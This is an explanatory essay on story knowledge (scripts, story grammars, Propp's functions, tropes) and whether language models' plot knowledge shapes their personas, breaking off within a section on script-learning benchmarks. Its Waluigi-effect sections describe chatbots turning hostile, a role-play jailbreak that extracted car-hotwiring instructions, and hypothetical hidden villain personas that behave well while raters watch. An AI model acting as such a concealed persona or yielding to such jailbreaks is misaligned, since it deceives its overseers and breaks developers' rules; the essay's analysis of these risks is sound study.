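# What language models know about stories: scripts, plots and endings, and whether that knowledge shifts their personas

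## What are scripts, story grammars, plot functions and tropes?

Story knowledge is general knowledge of how events follow one another in life and in fiction, such as what happens in a restaurant, what a dragon wants, or when a hero comes home. Psychologists, folklorists and early AI researchers built theories of it because people cannot read even very simple texts without it. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) gives a three-sentence example: John goes to a restaurant. He orders lasagna. Some time later he pays and leaves. Any reader can infer that John ate the lasagna and that somebody probably brought him a bill, though neither is stated in the text. If the next sentence mentioned tomato stains on John's shirt, readers would understand how they got there without an explanation.

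A language model is a program that learns to predict text, but the words on the page alone are a poor guide to what comes next because writers leave out whatever readers can supply. To give tomato stains a higher probability than ink stains in a restaurant story, the model must have learned something that serves the same purpose as a reader's knowledge of restaurants. Some writers argue that a model's knowledge of stories also influences the character it presents to users. To judge that claim, we need a clear idea of what story knowledge consists of, and the older theories are a good source.

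### Schemas and scripts

In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported that people seldom retold stories as they had heard them. They dropped some details and added others, according to Stein (1978) in *How Children Understand Stories*. Bartlett concluded that memory for a story depends partly on mental structures the listener already has, which he called schemata. Later researchers used "schema" to mean any general knowledge structure with slots that a reader fills from a particular text. Bartlett predicted that when people retold a story with an unusual structure, they would make it more like the usual one. But he never specified what a story schema contains, so nobody could use his theory to predict how a given story would change.

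Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, described one kind of schema, the script, precisely enough to program. His 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand* defines a script as a fixed causal chain of the actions that normally make up a familiar situation, in which each action sets up the conditions for the next. Schank found a sign of scripts in the word "the". A story can have a man complain to "the waitress" without first mentioning a waitress, because the word "restaurant" already implies one. The chain can branch. A customer may order from a waiter or pick up food at a counter, and may pay at the table or at the till. The branches meet again at the actions that define the script, which for restaurants are eating and paying.

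Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea in a book of 1977. This is their restaurant script, slightly condensed from the version that Bower and colleagues adapted:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1: entering | The customer comes in, looks for a table, chooses a seat, goes to it and sits down |
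| Scene 2: ordering | The customer reads the menu, decides, signals the waitress and orders; she takes the order to the cook, who prepares the food |
| Scene 3: eating | The cook hands over the food, the waitress brings it and the customer eats |
| Scene 4: exiting | The waitress writes the bill and brings it; the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

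The full version lists 24 separate actions, of which the lasagna story mentions four.

Bower and colleagues tested whether people have scripts in memory. They asked 33 Stanford students to list what people generally do when they eat at a restaurant. The students listed 730 actions in total, and only four of those appeared on just one list. In a later experiment, 18 students read 18 short stories and wrote down what they remembered after a 20-minute break. When a student had read only one story from a given script, 19 percent of the actions recalled were ones that the script implied but the text had left out. When the student had also read a second story from the same script (a visit to the dentist, say, as well as one to the doctor), the figure was 31 percent. A third story did not raise it further. Students still recalled two to three times as many stated actions as unstated ones, so the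 script filled gaps in their memory of the text but did not replace it. They also tended to put scrambled script actions back into their familiar order.

Scripts cover only routines. Schank illustrates this limit with a man who wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and goes out to get some arsenic. Nobody has a script for becoming a supervisor, so the reader has to reason from a goal (power) to the plans that might achieve it. Stories also tend to report the places where a routine breaks down. In an example from *Scripts*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page, a man orders a big steak, finds that he has forgotten his wallet and ends up washing dishes. The restaurant script makes the forgotten wallet unexpected but doesn't include it. In the last of Bower and colleagues' experiments, readers remembered events like this, which bear on the character's goal, better than the script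 actions around them.

### Story grammars

David Rumelhart, a cognitive psychologist, looked for the structure of the story itself. Rumelhart (1975), in *Notes on a schema for stories*, presented a story grammar, a set of rewrite rules that say which parts a story has and in what order, much as a sentence grammar rewrites "sentence" as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Lang and Goldman (1992), in *Toward a Knowledge Representation for Simple Narratives*, reproduce all eleven rules. Here are ten of them, with a bar for "or" and brackets around optional parts:

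```
Story             →  Setting + Episode
Setting           →  States
Episode           →  Event + Reaction
Event             →  Episode | Change of state | Action | Event + Event
Reaction          →  Internal response + Overt response
Internal response →  Emotion | Desire
Overt response    →  Action | Attempts
Attempt           →  Plan + Application
Application       →  (Preactions) + Action + Consequence
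Consequence       →  Reaction | Event
```

To derive a story, start from the top line and keep replacing each term by what stands to the right of its arrow, until only sentences remain:

```
Setting (state)                        A fox lived beside a vineyard.
Episode
  Event (change of state)              One morning the grapes turned ripe.
  Reaction
    Internal response (desire)         The fox wanted them.
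    Overt response (attempt)
      Plan                             It decided to jump for the lowest bunch.
      Application
        Action                         It jumped.
        Consequence (change of state)  The bunch fell to the ground.
```

Most of the rules also specify how the parts must relate. The setting has to allow the episode, the event has to initiate the reaction, and the desire has to motivate the attempt. So a sentence about the price of wine would not work in the third line. Because an event can itself be an episode, the rules can apply to their own output and generate stories with no limit on length.

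Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson revised the grammar in 1977 and used it to predict what people remember. *Sticking to Syntax* (Hayes and Kelly, 1985) lists the six parts of their version as setting, beginning, reaction, attempt, outcome and ending. From the age of six to adulthood, people recalled settings, beginnings and outcomes better than reactions and endings. Adults also routinely mentioned the attempts, but young children often left them out. Hayes and Kelly found a broadly similar pattern when they showed 14 preschoolers a Sesame Street sketch in which the Cookie Monster plays an outlaw. The children recalled 39 percent of the attempts, 35 percent of the outcomes and 1 percent of the reactions. They recalled 11 percent of the beginning, which was less than Hayes and Kelly had expected based on the grammar.

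Other experiments tested the order of the parts. When Stein and Christine Glenn moved one part of a story out of place, the children who heard it retold it in something closer to the expected order. They also gave children twelve separate sentences and asked them to make a good story. The order eleven-year-olds chose correlated .77 with the order in the grammar, compared with .44 for seven-year-olds. Many of the seven-year-olds' stories made sense anyway, which suggests that the grammar was stricter than it needed to be.

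In 1979 John Black and Robert Wilensky criticized the whole approach. One of their objections was that the grammars fail to separate stories from non-stories, because a description of a procedure can satisfy the rules. For example, a man in a hallway sees his shoelace come undone, wants it tied, decides to kneel, pulls the knot tight, and the shoe stays on. This fills every slot in the rules above, but hardly anyone would call it a story. *Plan Understanding, Narrative Comprehension, and Story Schemas* (Brewer, 1982) also used shoe-tying to make this objection. Black and Wilensky thought a story also needs a point, meaning something that gives a reader a reason to care. Wilensky later argued in *Story grammars versus story points* (1983) that comparing stories with sentences was a category error, because stories are not textual objects in the way that sentences are.

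In defense of the grammars, *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981) lists mistakes in Black and Wilensky's use of formal language theory and non sequiturs in their discussion of non-stories. Lang and Goldman concede that Rumelhart's rules exclude too little and that his notes on how the parts relate are vague. But they point out that Black and Wilensky took their examples from stories more modern than the folktales Rumelhart had in mind, and passed over the recall experiments. The recall experiments seem the better reply, because a grammar can fail as a definition of "story" and still describe something that readers know and use.

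Even that reply is weakened by an experiment that Brewer ran with Edward Lichtenstein. They showed people videotapes of an actor doing mundane tasks, such as setting up a slide projector, and then tested their memory of the actions. Viewers remembered goal-directed actions better than other ones, and in recall they moved out-of-place actions back to where they belonged in the plan. Researchers had taken essentially the same findings as support for story grammars, but these videotapes told no story. Brewer concluded that the recall results come mostly from people's knowledge of plans. Good recall of desires, attempts and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that readers have a story schema, though the experiment does not prove that they lack one.

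Brewer himself thought that stories exist to entertain, and that they do so by producing suspense, surprise or curiosity in the reader. He and Lichtenstein tested this with narratives such as one in which a man drives home without trouble while the reader knows that the car's gas line is leaking. Without the sentence about the leak, the narrative would only describe a man driving home. People judged narratives like this to be stories, even though the character faces no difficulty.

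### Events, their telling, and Propp's functions

That example depends on a distinction that literary theorists had drawn decades earlier. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, use "fabula" for the events of a story in the order they happened, and "discourse" for how the text presents them, including their order and the narrator's voice. A flashback changes the discourse but not the fabula. Children learn to keep the two apart. In an experiment Stein describes, some stories gave the outcome early (a fish is yanked into a boat) and then went back with a phrase like "This happened because". Ten-year-olds remembered these stories as well as ones in the normal order, but most of the rearrangements lowered six-year-olds' recall.

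The best-known theory of the fabula comes from the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp, whose *Morphology of the Folktale* appeared in 1928. Propp noticed that tales with different characters repeat the same actions. Lakoff (1972), in *Structural Complexity in Fairy Tales*, quotes four of his examples: a king gives the hero an eagle, an old man gives him a horse, a sorcerer gives him a boat, and a princess gives him a ring with young men inside it. Each time, the gift carries him to another kingdom. Propp called the constant element a function, which is a character's action defined partly by its place in the tale. Receiving a hundred rubles therefore belongs to one function when a father gives his son the money and the son buys a magic horse with it, and to another when the hero gets it for his bravery and the tale ends there.

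Propp counted 31 functions in Russian fairy tales and held that they always come in the same order. No tale has to contain all of them, but the ones that are present keep their sequence. Lakoff, a linguist who wrote the paper as a student in 1964, made up a tale to show how the labels work:

| What happens | Function |
|---|---|
| Ivan hears a warning never to leave his sister alone at home | Interdiction |
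| He leaves her alone | Violation |
| A dragon carries her off | Villainy |
| Ivan finds out and sets off after them | Departure |
| An old man asks him a riddle | Test by a donor |
| Ivan gets the answer right | Hero's reaction |
| The old man gives him a horse and a sword | Receipt of a magical agent |
| The horse takes him to the dragon's kingdom | Use of the magical agent |
| Ivan fights the dragon | Struggle |
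| He kills it with the sword | Victory |
| He frees his sister | Misfortune put right |
| He receives a medal for heroism from the 4-H Club | Reward |

Lakoff wanted to show that a fixed list of functions is too simple. Heroes often have a complete second adventure before they settle the first one, and a device that only steps from one function to the next cannot keep track of tales nested to any depth. The dragon Ivan kills must also be the one that took his sister, because a tale in which he kills the wrong dragon is either senseless or a joke. Ordinary rewrite rules can enforce this only with a separate rule for every possible villain, so Lakoff proposed the more powerful rules that Noam Chomsky had introduced for sentences. Propp had noticed some of this himself. He wrote that many functions come in pairs, such as struggle and victory, and that each new villainy starts a new "move", of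 which one tale may have several.

Even so, a program can produce simple tales from little more than a list of Propp's functions. Liu and colleagues describe one of the first story generators, which the linguist Joseph Grimes built around 1960. It picked some of the functions at random, put them in their proper order and filled in templates to produce tales in English or Spanish.

A trope is a recurring storytelling device that audiences recognise, such as the heroic sacrifice or the ally who was evil all along. It has more specific content than one of Propp's functions and a less fixed place in the plot. Propp's "villainy" covers any harm that sets a tale going, whoever does it, while the trope of the trusted adviser who wants the throne specifies a type of villain and his relation to the victim. This trope usually includes a scene in which the truth comes out, but it doesn't fix when. Because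 audiences recognise the trope and expect that scene, a storyteller may delay it or make the adviser innocent, whereas the people who told the tales Propp studied didn't need any notion of a donor function. A trope can also depend as much on how the story is told as on its events, since the evil ally is no surprise if the narrator reveals his scheme in chapter one. Other tropes, like the mad scientist, are types of character and come with no particular plot.

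### Character knowledge and plot knowledge

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. A base model has had only this training. If a user gives it the first half of a fairy tale, it will write a second half. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to turn a base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The persona is the character, with traits and aims, that the model's output expresses. A finished assistant's persona is usually helpful and polite, but users can ask for a different character, such as a dragon.

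A language model can pick up some knowledge of which events follow which from text alone, without anyone writing a restaurant script into it or telling it what an event is. Pichotta and Mooney (2016), in *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference*, point out that the scripts of the 1970s were brittle and very hard for a program to learn. They trained small neural networks on Wikipedia to predict the next sentence of an article. Some networks worked with events that a parser had extracted (who did what to whom), and others saw only the raw words. The raw-word networks predicted the right events about as well as the others. However, predicting the next sentence of an encyclopedia article is a much more limited task than following a plot.

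How far that knowledge could shift a persona depends on whether it is about characters or plot. Character knowledge covers how a type of character behaves, while plot knowledge covers which events follow which, and at what point in a story. In Lakoff's tale, character knowledge includes the fact that dragons carry off young women and put up a fight. Plot knowledge includes the fact that the riddle comes before the sword, and that little besides the rescue and the reward follows the dragon's death. Someone could know how dragons behave without knowing that the old man by the road matters to the plot.

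The experiments on human readers do not separate knowledge of characters from knowledge of plots very well. If Brewer is right about the slide projector, much of what looked like knowledge of story structure is knowledge of how people pursue goals, which is closer to knowing characters than plots. The two differ most clearly in timing. Suppose a conversation begins like a story about a treacherous machine, and the model plays the machine. With character knowledge alone, nothing would delay the treachery, and it could show from the first reply. With plot knowledge as well, the model would act loyal for most of the story and turn on its master at about the point where machines in such stories do.

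## What do trope theories predict about a model's persona?

According to a trope theory, a model's persona changes as a character would in the kind of story the context resembles. The best-known trope theory is the Waluigi effect, which Cleo Nardo described in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi (LessWrong, *Waluigi Effect*, 2023). Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

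### The Waluigi argument

Nardo starts from simulator theory, which a writer using the name janus proposed in 2022. The theory describes a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra that the simulator runs. Training rewards the model only for predicting text, whichever character is speaking. The same model can therefore continue a saint's sermon or a murderer's confession, and it can make a character's plans fail when the story makes that likely. Most prompts fit more than one character, so the model's next words reflect a mixture of all the characters that could have produced the text so far, weighted by how common each is in the training data and how well each fits the text.

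In Nardo's example, a developer who wants a chatbot that dislikes croissants writes a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible and adds that a full English breakfast is the only one for a patriot like him. Nardo asks how a reader would interpret this dialogue on the first page of a novel. Bob might simply hate croissants, or he might live under a regime that dictates what people eat for breakfast, hide his real tastes from the authorities and lead the uprising by the last chapter. The prompt is consistent with both versions of Bob, and the model's output is a mixture of the two.

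Nardo gives three reasons why the other Bob would be the opposite of the first rather than just anyone, and regards them as one explanation in different words. First, rules tend to appear near violations of them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants makes a reader expect that somebody will discuss them. Second, once a character has been described, describing its opposite takes little extra information. Most of the information needed to specify a character is about which traits matter, such as politeness or honesty, and very little is about which end of each scale the character is on. Third, stories pair heroes with their opposites. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, and 13 minutes in we meet Cruella de Vil, who hates dogs and wants fur. According to Nardo, a reader can guess the antagonist's traits from the protagonist's, as well as when the two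 will meet and what will happen, and a model can too.

A Bob who secretly loves croissants will speak against them for as long as he is pretending, so anti-croissant remarks never rule him out, but a single declaration of love for croissants rules out the sincere Bob. From this Nardo concluded that the villain (or rebel, in Bob's case) is an attractor, a state that the conversation can fall into but doesn't leave, and that a long enough conversation will end there. Nardo's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot (also known as Sydney), which became notorious in early 2023 for turning rude and rebellious. In the transcripts Nardo cited, it switched from polite to hostile but never back.

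### Does the villain ever switch back?

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that a character who becomes bad never becomes good again. Suppose a good character has a 1 percent chance of becoming bad at each turn of the conversation and no chance of returning. The probability that it is still good is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, after 100 turns and less than 0.01 after 500. Without a way back, any fixed chance of switching, however small, brings this probability toward zero as the conversation continues.

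Now give the villain a 3 percent chance of turning good again at each turn. If v is the probability that the character is a villain, then it changes like this from one turn to the next:

```
v(next) = v + 0.01 × (1 − v) − 0.03 × v
```

It stops changing when the two flows are equal, that is when 0.01 × (1 − v) = 0.03 × v, which gives v = 0.25. In general the villain's long-run share is the rate of turning bad divided by the sum of the two rates. Here is how it varies when the chance of turning bad stays at 1 percent:

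| Chance of return per turn | Villain's share after 100 turns | Villain's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 3% | 25% | 25% |

The conjecture therefore depends on the difference between the two rates. Transcripts in which a chatbot turns hostile are weak evidence for it unless we also know how often hostile chatbots recover.

Readers of the post gave several reasons to think they do recover. Stories contain characters who only pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, and villains who reform. Nardo replied that secretly good villains probably carry little weight in the mixture, and that a double agent would still deceive people and hand over forbidden information. Another commenter doubted that villains often redeem themselves without a hero's help, and asked for three examples. Someone gave a longer list, including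 Megamind and Gru from *Despicable Me*, and noted that several of the characters reform after taking in a child.

A subtler suggestion in the same thread was that how a model can return to a good character depends on whether the betrayal is still in its context window, the stretch of recent text it can take into account. While the betrayal is in the window, a return requires a story in which someone goes from good to bad to good, which is fairly rare. Once it has dropped out, a story about a bad character who reforms is enough.

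In some informal trials, models also returned from bad behavior to good. One commenter had a model continue a story about an AI called VAUNT, which frequently took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent at around the thirtieth event. Others found that ChatGPT went back to its usual manner soon after a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules), and that Bing sometimes recovered too. In the Bing conversation that Nardo singled out, the user had never tried to steer it back. These trials are too few to estimate how often models return, but they show that it can happen. A commenter on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up essay of the same month, argued more generally that a model can eventually leave any state because it gives every possible token some probability.

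### Other objections to the Waluigi effect

The arithmetic above treats the chance of turning bad as constant, but Nardo's own premises suggest it should fall. One commenter imagined a good character who always outputs A and a hidden villain who outputs A or B with equal probability. If the two characters are equally likely at the start, each A doubles the odds in favor of the good one. After ten As, the villain's probability is 1 in 1,025. Measured from the start, the chance of ever seeing a B is at most 50 percent, however long the conversation lasts. Nardo accepted that the original argument had been sloppy.

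Other readers tried to defend the argument by appealing to the limited context window. If a model sees only the last ten outputs, the villain's probability can never fall below 1 in 1,025, because older evidence keeps dropping out. If a villain who has output one B goes on outputting Bs, the window will always contain evidence against the good character, and the conversation must end with the villain. Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) develops a toy model of this kind, in which the hostile state takes over from any starting point.

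The rescue works in principle, but the switch can take a very long time. In the ten-output example, the chance of a B settles at 1 in 2,050 per output, so it takes about 1,400 outputs for a switch to become more likely than not. With a window of 20 outputs, it takes about 1.5 million. Nardo replied differently, arguing that training has already removed villains this careless and that those that remain behave perfectly until a particular phrase sets them off. Good behavior is then almost no evidence that the model isn't one of them, but the switch depends mainly on whether the user happens to say the phrase, and much less on the length of the conversation.

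One reader thought real switches came sooner than the limited context window could explain. Another had never seen one and suspected the examples of early switches were cherry-picked. A third pointed out that the state models most often get stuck in when generating text is endless repetition of the same words, which a trope theory gives no reason to expect. In the follow-up, Nardo agreed that villains are neither the only such states nor the most likely.

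Some readers questioned the headline claim. One argued that training a chatbot to be nice makes meanness harder to elicit, and that people notice the remaining cases more because they are rare. Even if reversals are common, tropes may not be the cause. Nardo's argument that flipping a trait takes little information doesn't depend on stories, so it should also hold for a model trained without novels. A commenter disputed that argument by counting tokens. Adding "evil" to a short prompt about Captain Picard of *Star Trek* accounts for between a fifth and a third of the description, which is not negligible. Nobody in the discussion ran an experiment that could separate the two causes, for instance by comparing traits whose reversal is a familiar plot twist with traits that take as little information to reverse but have no such twist.

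The dispute about post-training is harder to settle by argument. Developers have people rate a model's answers and train it to give answers like the highly rated ones. Nardo thought this could not remove a hidden villain, who behaves well while the raters are watching, and might make the problem worse. Critics replied that a villain who never slips during training gets the same ratings as the good character, so training does not favor him, while one who sometimes slips gets lower ratings and becomes less likely. This seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that training leaves villains who never slip about as likely as before. That conclusion is weaker than Nardo's but still not reassuring.

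Another commenter expected the problem to fade as models learned from more conversations with AI assistants. In early 2023 the training data contained few of these, so a model had to rely on fiction to predict how such a conversation would go. A model trained on many conversations in which the assistant stayed helpful, or recovered after a small lapse, could learn that they are a separate kind of text in which the conventions of novels don't apply. The commenter also regretted that the Sydney transcripts would now be in the training data.

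### The persona selection model

Three years later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, published *The Persona Selection Model*, which presents a theory similar to simulator theory but more careful. They say the idea is not original and credit janus, among others. They distinguish the language model from the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes when a user talks to it. Before post-training, a developer can get a crude assistant by giving the model a dialogue to continue. Post-training, in their view, refines that character without changing what kind of thing it is. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Persona selection model* (2026), the finished assistant is still a human-like character that the model plays, only one that developers have shaped more closely.

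*The Persona Selection Model* sets out the theory formally in four parts. First, training on text teaches the model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses that the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, each post-training example is evidence that raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and lowers the weight of the others. Third, the result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of the conversation still affect which Assistant appears. Fourth, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves, so one can predict its behavior by asking what the Assistant would do. The theory does not imply that the Assistant is the same in every context, that the model always stays in character, or that the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does.

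All of this requires knowledge of characters. Suppose developers train a model to slip security holes into code without being asked. The theory predicts that the Assistant will become more malicious elsewhere too, because a malicious or subversive character would write such code. To draw this inference, a model has to know which traits and actions go together in a person, but not what happens next in any story. If each example is a separate piece of evidence, developers could shuffle the examples and, in theory, end up with the same Assistant. Shuffling the events of Ivan's tale, by contrast, could break the plot by putting his medal before the dragon's actions.

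Marks and colleagues do consider plots, but as a possible influence from outside the Assistant. A model might be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is only one character. In a story like *Breaking Bad*, the Assistant would be sincerely helpful at first and become corrupt later. In one like *The Manchurian Candidate*, it would be a sleeper agent without knowing it. Examining the Assistant's aims at the start would reveal nothing wrong, because it would not intend to change. The danger would come from the narrative, or from its implied author. Marks and colleagues call this "narrative agency" and leave open whether it occurs.

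### What a trope theory has to assume

The Waluigi effect falls somewhere between character knowledge and plot knowledge. The hidden villain is present from the first line, and knowing how impostors behave is mostly character knowledge. In the simplest calculation, he is as likely to reveal himself on turn 2 as on turn 90, so the effect requires no plot knowledge. If it did depend on plot knowledge, most betrayals would come late.

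Nardo sometimes relied on the model's knowledge of plot too. In one of Nardo's jailbreaks, rebels have freed ChatGPT's character from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and ask him to prove his loyalty. A reader who tried it got instructions for hotwiring a car, followed by a lecture about the law. When the reader continued the story and had another rebel demand a second proof, the model refused. Nardo thought the model became more willing to break character because two loyalty tests on the same page, with no plot between them, don't look like ordinary fiction. This explanation depends on the order and spacing of events. But the second request was also for different material, which OpenAI may have trained the model more heavily to refuse, so we can't tell from this episode which explanation is right.

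For a plot to move a model's persona in the way a trope theory predicts, five things have to be true of the model:

1. **It knows the typical order of events.** Otherwise it has no basis for placing a betrayal after a period of loyal service.
2. **It recognises tropes, and does so early.** A servant with suspiciously many rules has to count as a possible rebel before he rebels.
3. **It can locate itself in a plot.** The fortieth turn of a conversation could belong to the first chapter or the climax, and a chat has no page numbers to show how much is left.
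4. **It infers the genre.** Nardo admits that Bob could be in a romantic comedy or an advertisement, where he might well go on disliking croissants.
5. **It lets all this govern its own conduct.** A model could explain exactly when the machine in a story will turn on its master, and still answer the next question about a spreadsheet as the same helpful assistant.

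## Do language models know the usual order of everyday events?

To place a betrayal after years of loyal service, a model must know that some events usually come after others. This knowledge is easiest to look for in routines such as baking a cake, because most adults roughly agree on the order and, unlike plots, routines aren't designed to surprise a reader. Researchers in the 1970s wrote scripts for such routines by hand, but this took too much work to do for more than a few. Later researchers tried to build programs that could learn scripts from text.

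### Learning scripts from newspapers

A narrative event chain is a set of events that involve the same person, the protagonist, with some information about their order. In *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, Chambers and Jurafsky (2008) used a program that learned such chains from about a million newswire articles. The program reduced each event to a verb and the protagonist's grammatical role. It treated "push" with the protagonist as subject and "push" with the protagonist as object as different events, because the person pushed is the one likely to fall.

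To find out which events belong together, the program counted how often two events involved the same person and compared that with how often it would happen by chance. This comparison is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

```
pmi(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

score(candidate) = pmi(event 1, candidate) + ... + pmi(event n, candidate)
```

P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two events together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. PMI is positive if the events occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they occur together less often. To predict another event in a chain, the program added up each candidate's PMI with every known event.

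Suppose we know that the police arrested a woman and a jury convicted her. In the invented figures below, arrests and convictions each appear in 1 percent of stories, and the logarithms are natural.

| Candidate | Share of stories | Together with the arrest (chance) | Together with the conviction (chance) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge sentences her | 1% | 0.3% (0.01%) | 0.5% (0.01%) | 3.4 + 3.9 = 7.3 |
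| She says something | 40% | 0.4% (0.4%) | 0.4% (0.4%) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| She wins something | 5% | 0.01% (0.05%) | 0.01% (0.05%) | −1.6 − 1.6 = −3.2 |

Saying something is by far the most common of the three events, but it scores zero because people say things in all kinds of stories.

When the real program had a chain with "pleaded", "admits" and "convicted", its best guesses were "sentenced", "paroled" and "fired", followed by "indicted", "fined" and "denied". These are mostly sensible, but an indictment comes before a plea and parole comes long after it. PMI measures whether events belong together and ignores their order. Chambers and Jurafsky needed a second program to work out the order, and it correctly judged whether one event in a news story came before another 72 percent of the time.

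Chambers and Jurafsky also invented a test, the narrative cloze, in which a program sees a chain of events with one removed and ranks the candidates that could fill the gap. In their example, a football player called McCann throws two interceptions, somebody pulls him aside and tells him he will start, and he then completes his first two passes. With "threw" removed, the program has to recover it from the other events. Its score is the position of the right answer in its ranking, so 1 is perfect. Over 740 tests, the average position was 1,160 out of roughly 9,000 candidates. A version that counted verbs in the same article without following a protagonist averaged 1,826. Neither score is impressive, but they meant the test as a way to compare programs and did not claim that even people could solve it.

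### Why guessing "said" scores well

The narrative cloze became the standard test of script learning, and later researchers generated the test items automatically. Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, ran 17,836 of these tests and included a baseline that ignored the story and ranked events by how common they were. On average, this baseline ranked the right answer 400th, PMI ranked it 1,115th, and a small language model trained on chains of events did best, ranking it 292nd. They concluded that either language models were better at learning scripts or the narrative cloze was the wrong test.

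Chambers (2017) thought the event cloze test had gone wrong. *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* gives an automatically extracted chain of ten events in which the protagonist "said" something five times. A program that always guesses "said" gets five out of ten on this chain, but only one out of six if each distinct event counts once, as in the original test. Variants of "said" made up a fifth of the newer test data.

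Pointwise mutual information (PMI) has the opposite bias and favors rare events. In Chambers's experiment, the right answer was among its top 50 guesses only 4 percent of the time. When he excluded events below a certain frequency, this rose to 39 percent, compared with 34 percent for the baseline that used only frequency. A simple model of which events follow each other in the text did better, at 47 percent. But texts don't always describe events in the order they happened. For example, a newspaper may report a criminal's sentence before it describes the crime.

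Pichotta and Mooney found that networks trained on raw words predicted events about as well as networks trained on extracted events, but the comparison depends heavily on the scoring. The raw-word network got the next event completely right 2.0 percent of the time and the event network 2.3 percent. Always guessing the most common event worked 0.2 percent of the time, so both networks had learned more than event frequency. When predictions got partial credit for having some of an event's parts right, the raw-word network scored 30.3, the event network 26.7 and the constant guess 26.5, so the event network did barely better than guessing the same event regardless of the article.

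Exact-match scores are low partly because writers seldom state what readers can guess. One test article said that a man called White died two days after Curly Bill shot him. The raw-word network predicted that the next sentence would say he was buried in a cemetery. That is probably true, but the writer's next sentence instead reported White's testimony that he thought the pistol had gone off by accident.

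### Asking a model for the whole script

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what happens when someone bakes a cake. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, tried 16 wordings of this request on three models of the time. BART and T5 produced nothing useful. GPT-2 wrote lists of steps, but one list had the cake baked, cooled and served at the table before it went into the oven at step six, and another added flour repeatedly.

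They then trained GPT-2 further on scripts that people had written for 35 everyday activities and tested it on five others, rotating through 40 activities. They scored its scripts with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. Scores rose from between 3 and 6 to between 31 and 32, depending on the wording of the request. A network of the same design that had the same script training, but had not first learned from ordinary text, scored only 14 to 19. GPT-2 had therefore learned something useful from ordinary text, even though it could not produce a decent script before the script training.

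BLEU is a crude measure of these scripts, and it did not correlate significantly with the two researchers' own ratings of them. They also tested GPT-2 on 14 new activities, using other models to filter and reorder its output. By their count, 77 percent of the events belonged to the activity and 83 percent of neighboring pairs were in the right order. The mistakes often came from confusing one activity with another, as when the script for "surf the internet" included driving to the beach and renting a surfboard.

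These errors mix up two kinds of knowledge, which events belong to a script and what order they come in. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, tested them separately on BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a text. They gave it three tasks:

- **Choosing the events.** BERT had to pick the steps of an activity, such as cleaning laundry, from a pool that included steps from many others. It scored 1 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed steps and false alarms. With further training, it reached about 40.
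- **Finding the first event.** It was right 18 percent of the time without further training, and no version did better than 28 percent.
- **Ordering the events.** Given the right steps, BERT had to say which of two came first, and a program assembled a full order from its answers. This order scored 64 out of 100 for overlap with a human script, and further training did not improve it.

Jin and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned the typical order of events well but hardly knew which events belong to an activity. Their conclusion about order seems too generous. They scored order by the longest sequence of steps that two scripts share, and even a random order scores fairly well on that measure. If you shuffle eight steps, on average 3.8 of them, or 47 percent, will still be in the right order relative to each other. BERT's low score for choosing events may also have more to do with the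 wording of the question than with what BERT knows. To show whether a step such as gathering dirty clothes is part of an activity such as doing laundry, BERT had to fill a blank between the two with "include" or "except", which is an odd way to ask.

### When a story skips or contradicts a step

People use scripts to understand stories that leave steps out, and rarely need to list the steps themselves. A closer comparison with human readers therefore has to test how a model handles a missing step. In *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) wrote 21 stories about everyday activities, each with an early event that makes a later one possible. In the cake story, a woman gets cake decorations and, some sentences later, adds star-shaped sprinkles. A second version says she had no decorations, and a third doesn't mention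 them.

In a timed reading experiment, 251 people read the stories. They took roughly a fifth longer to read about the sprinkles when the story had ruled out decorations than when it had mentioned them. When the story didn't say whether there were decorations, they read about as fast as when it had mentioned them, apparently because they assumed that someone who bakes a cake may well have sprinkles.

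For the models, Hong and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next word. The less a model expects a word, the higher its surprisal. The table compares the human result across all the stories with the surprisal of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in the cake story:

| Earlier in the story | People reading the later event | GPT-3's average surprisal at the sprinkles |
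|---|---|---|
| The enabling event happens | Fast | 20.31 |
| The story leaves it out | About as fast | 27.94 |
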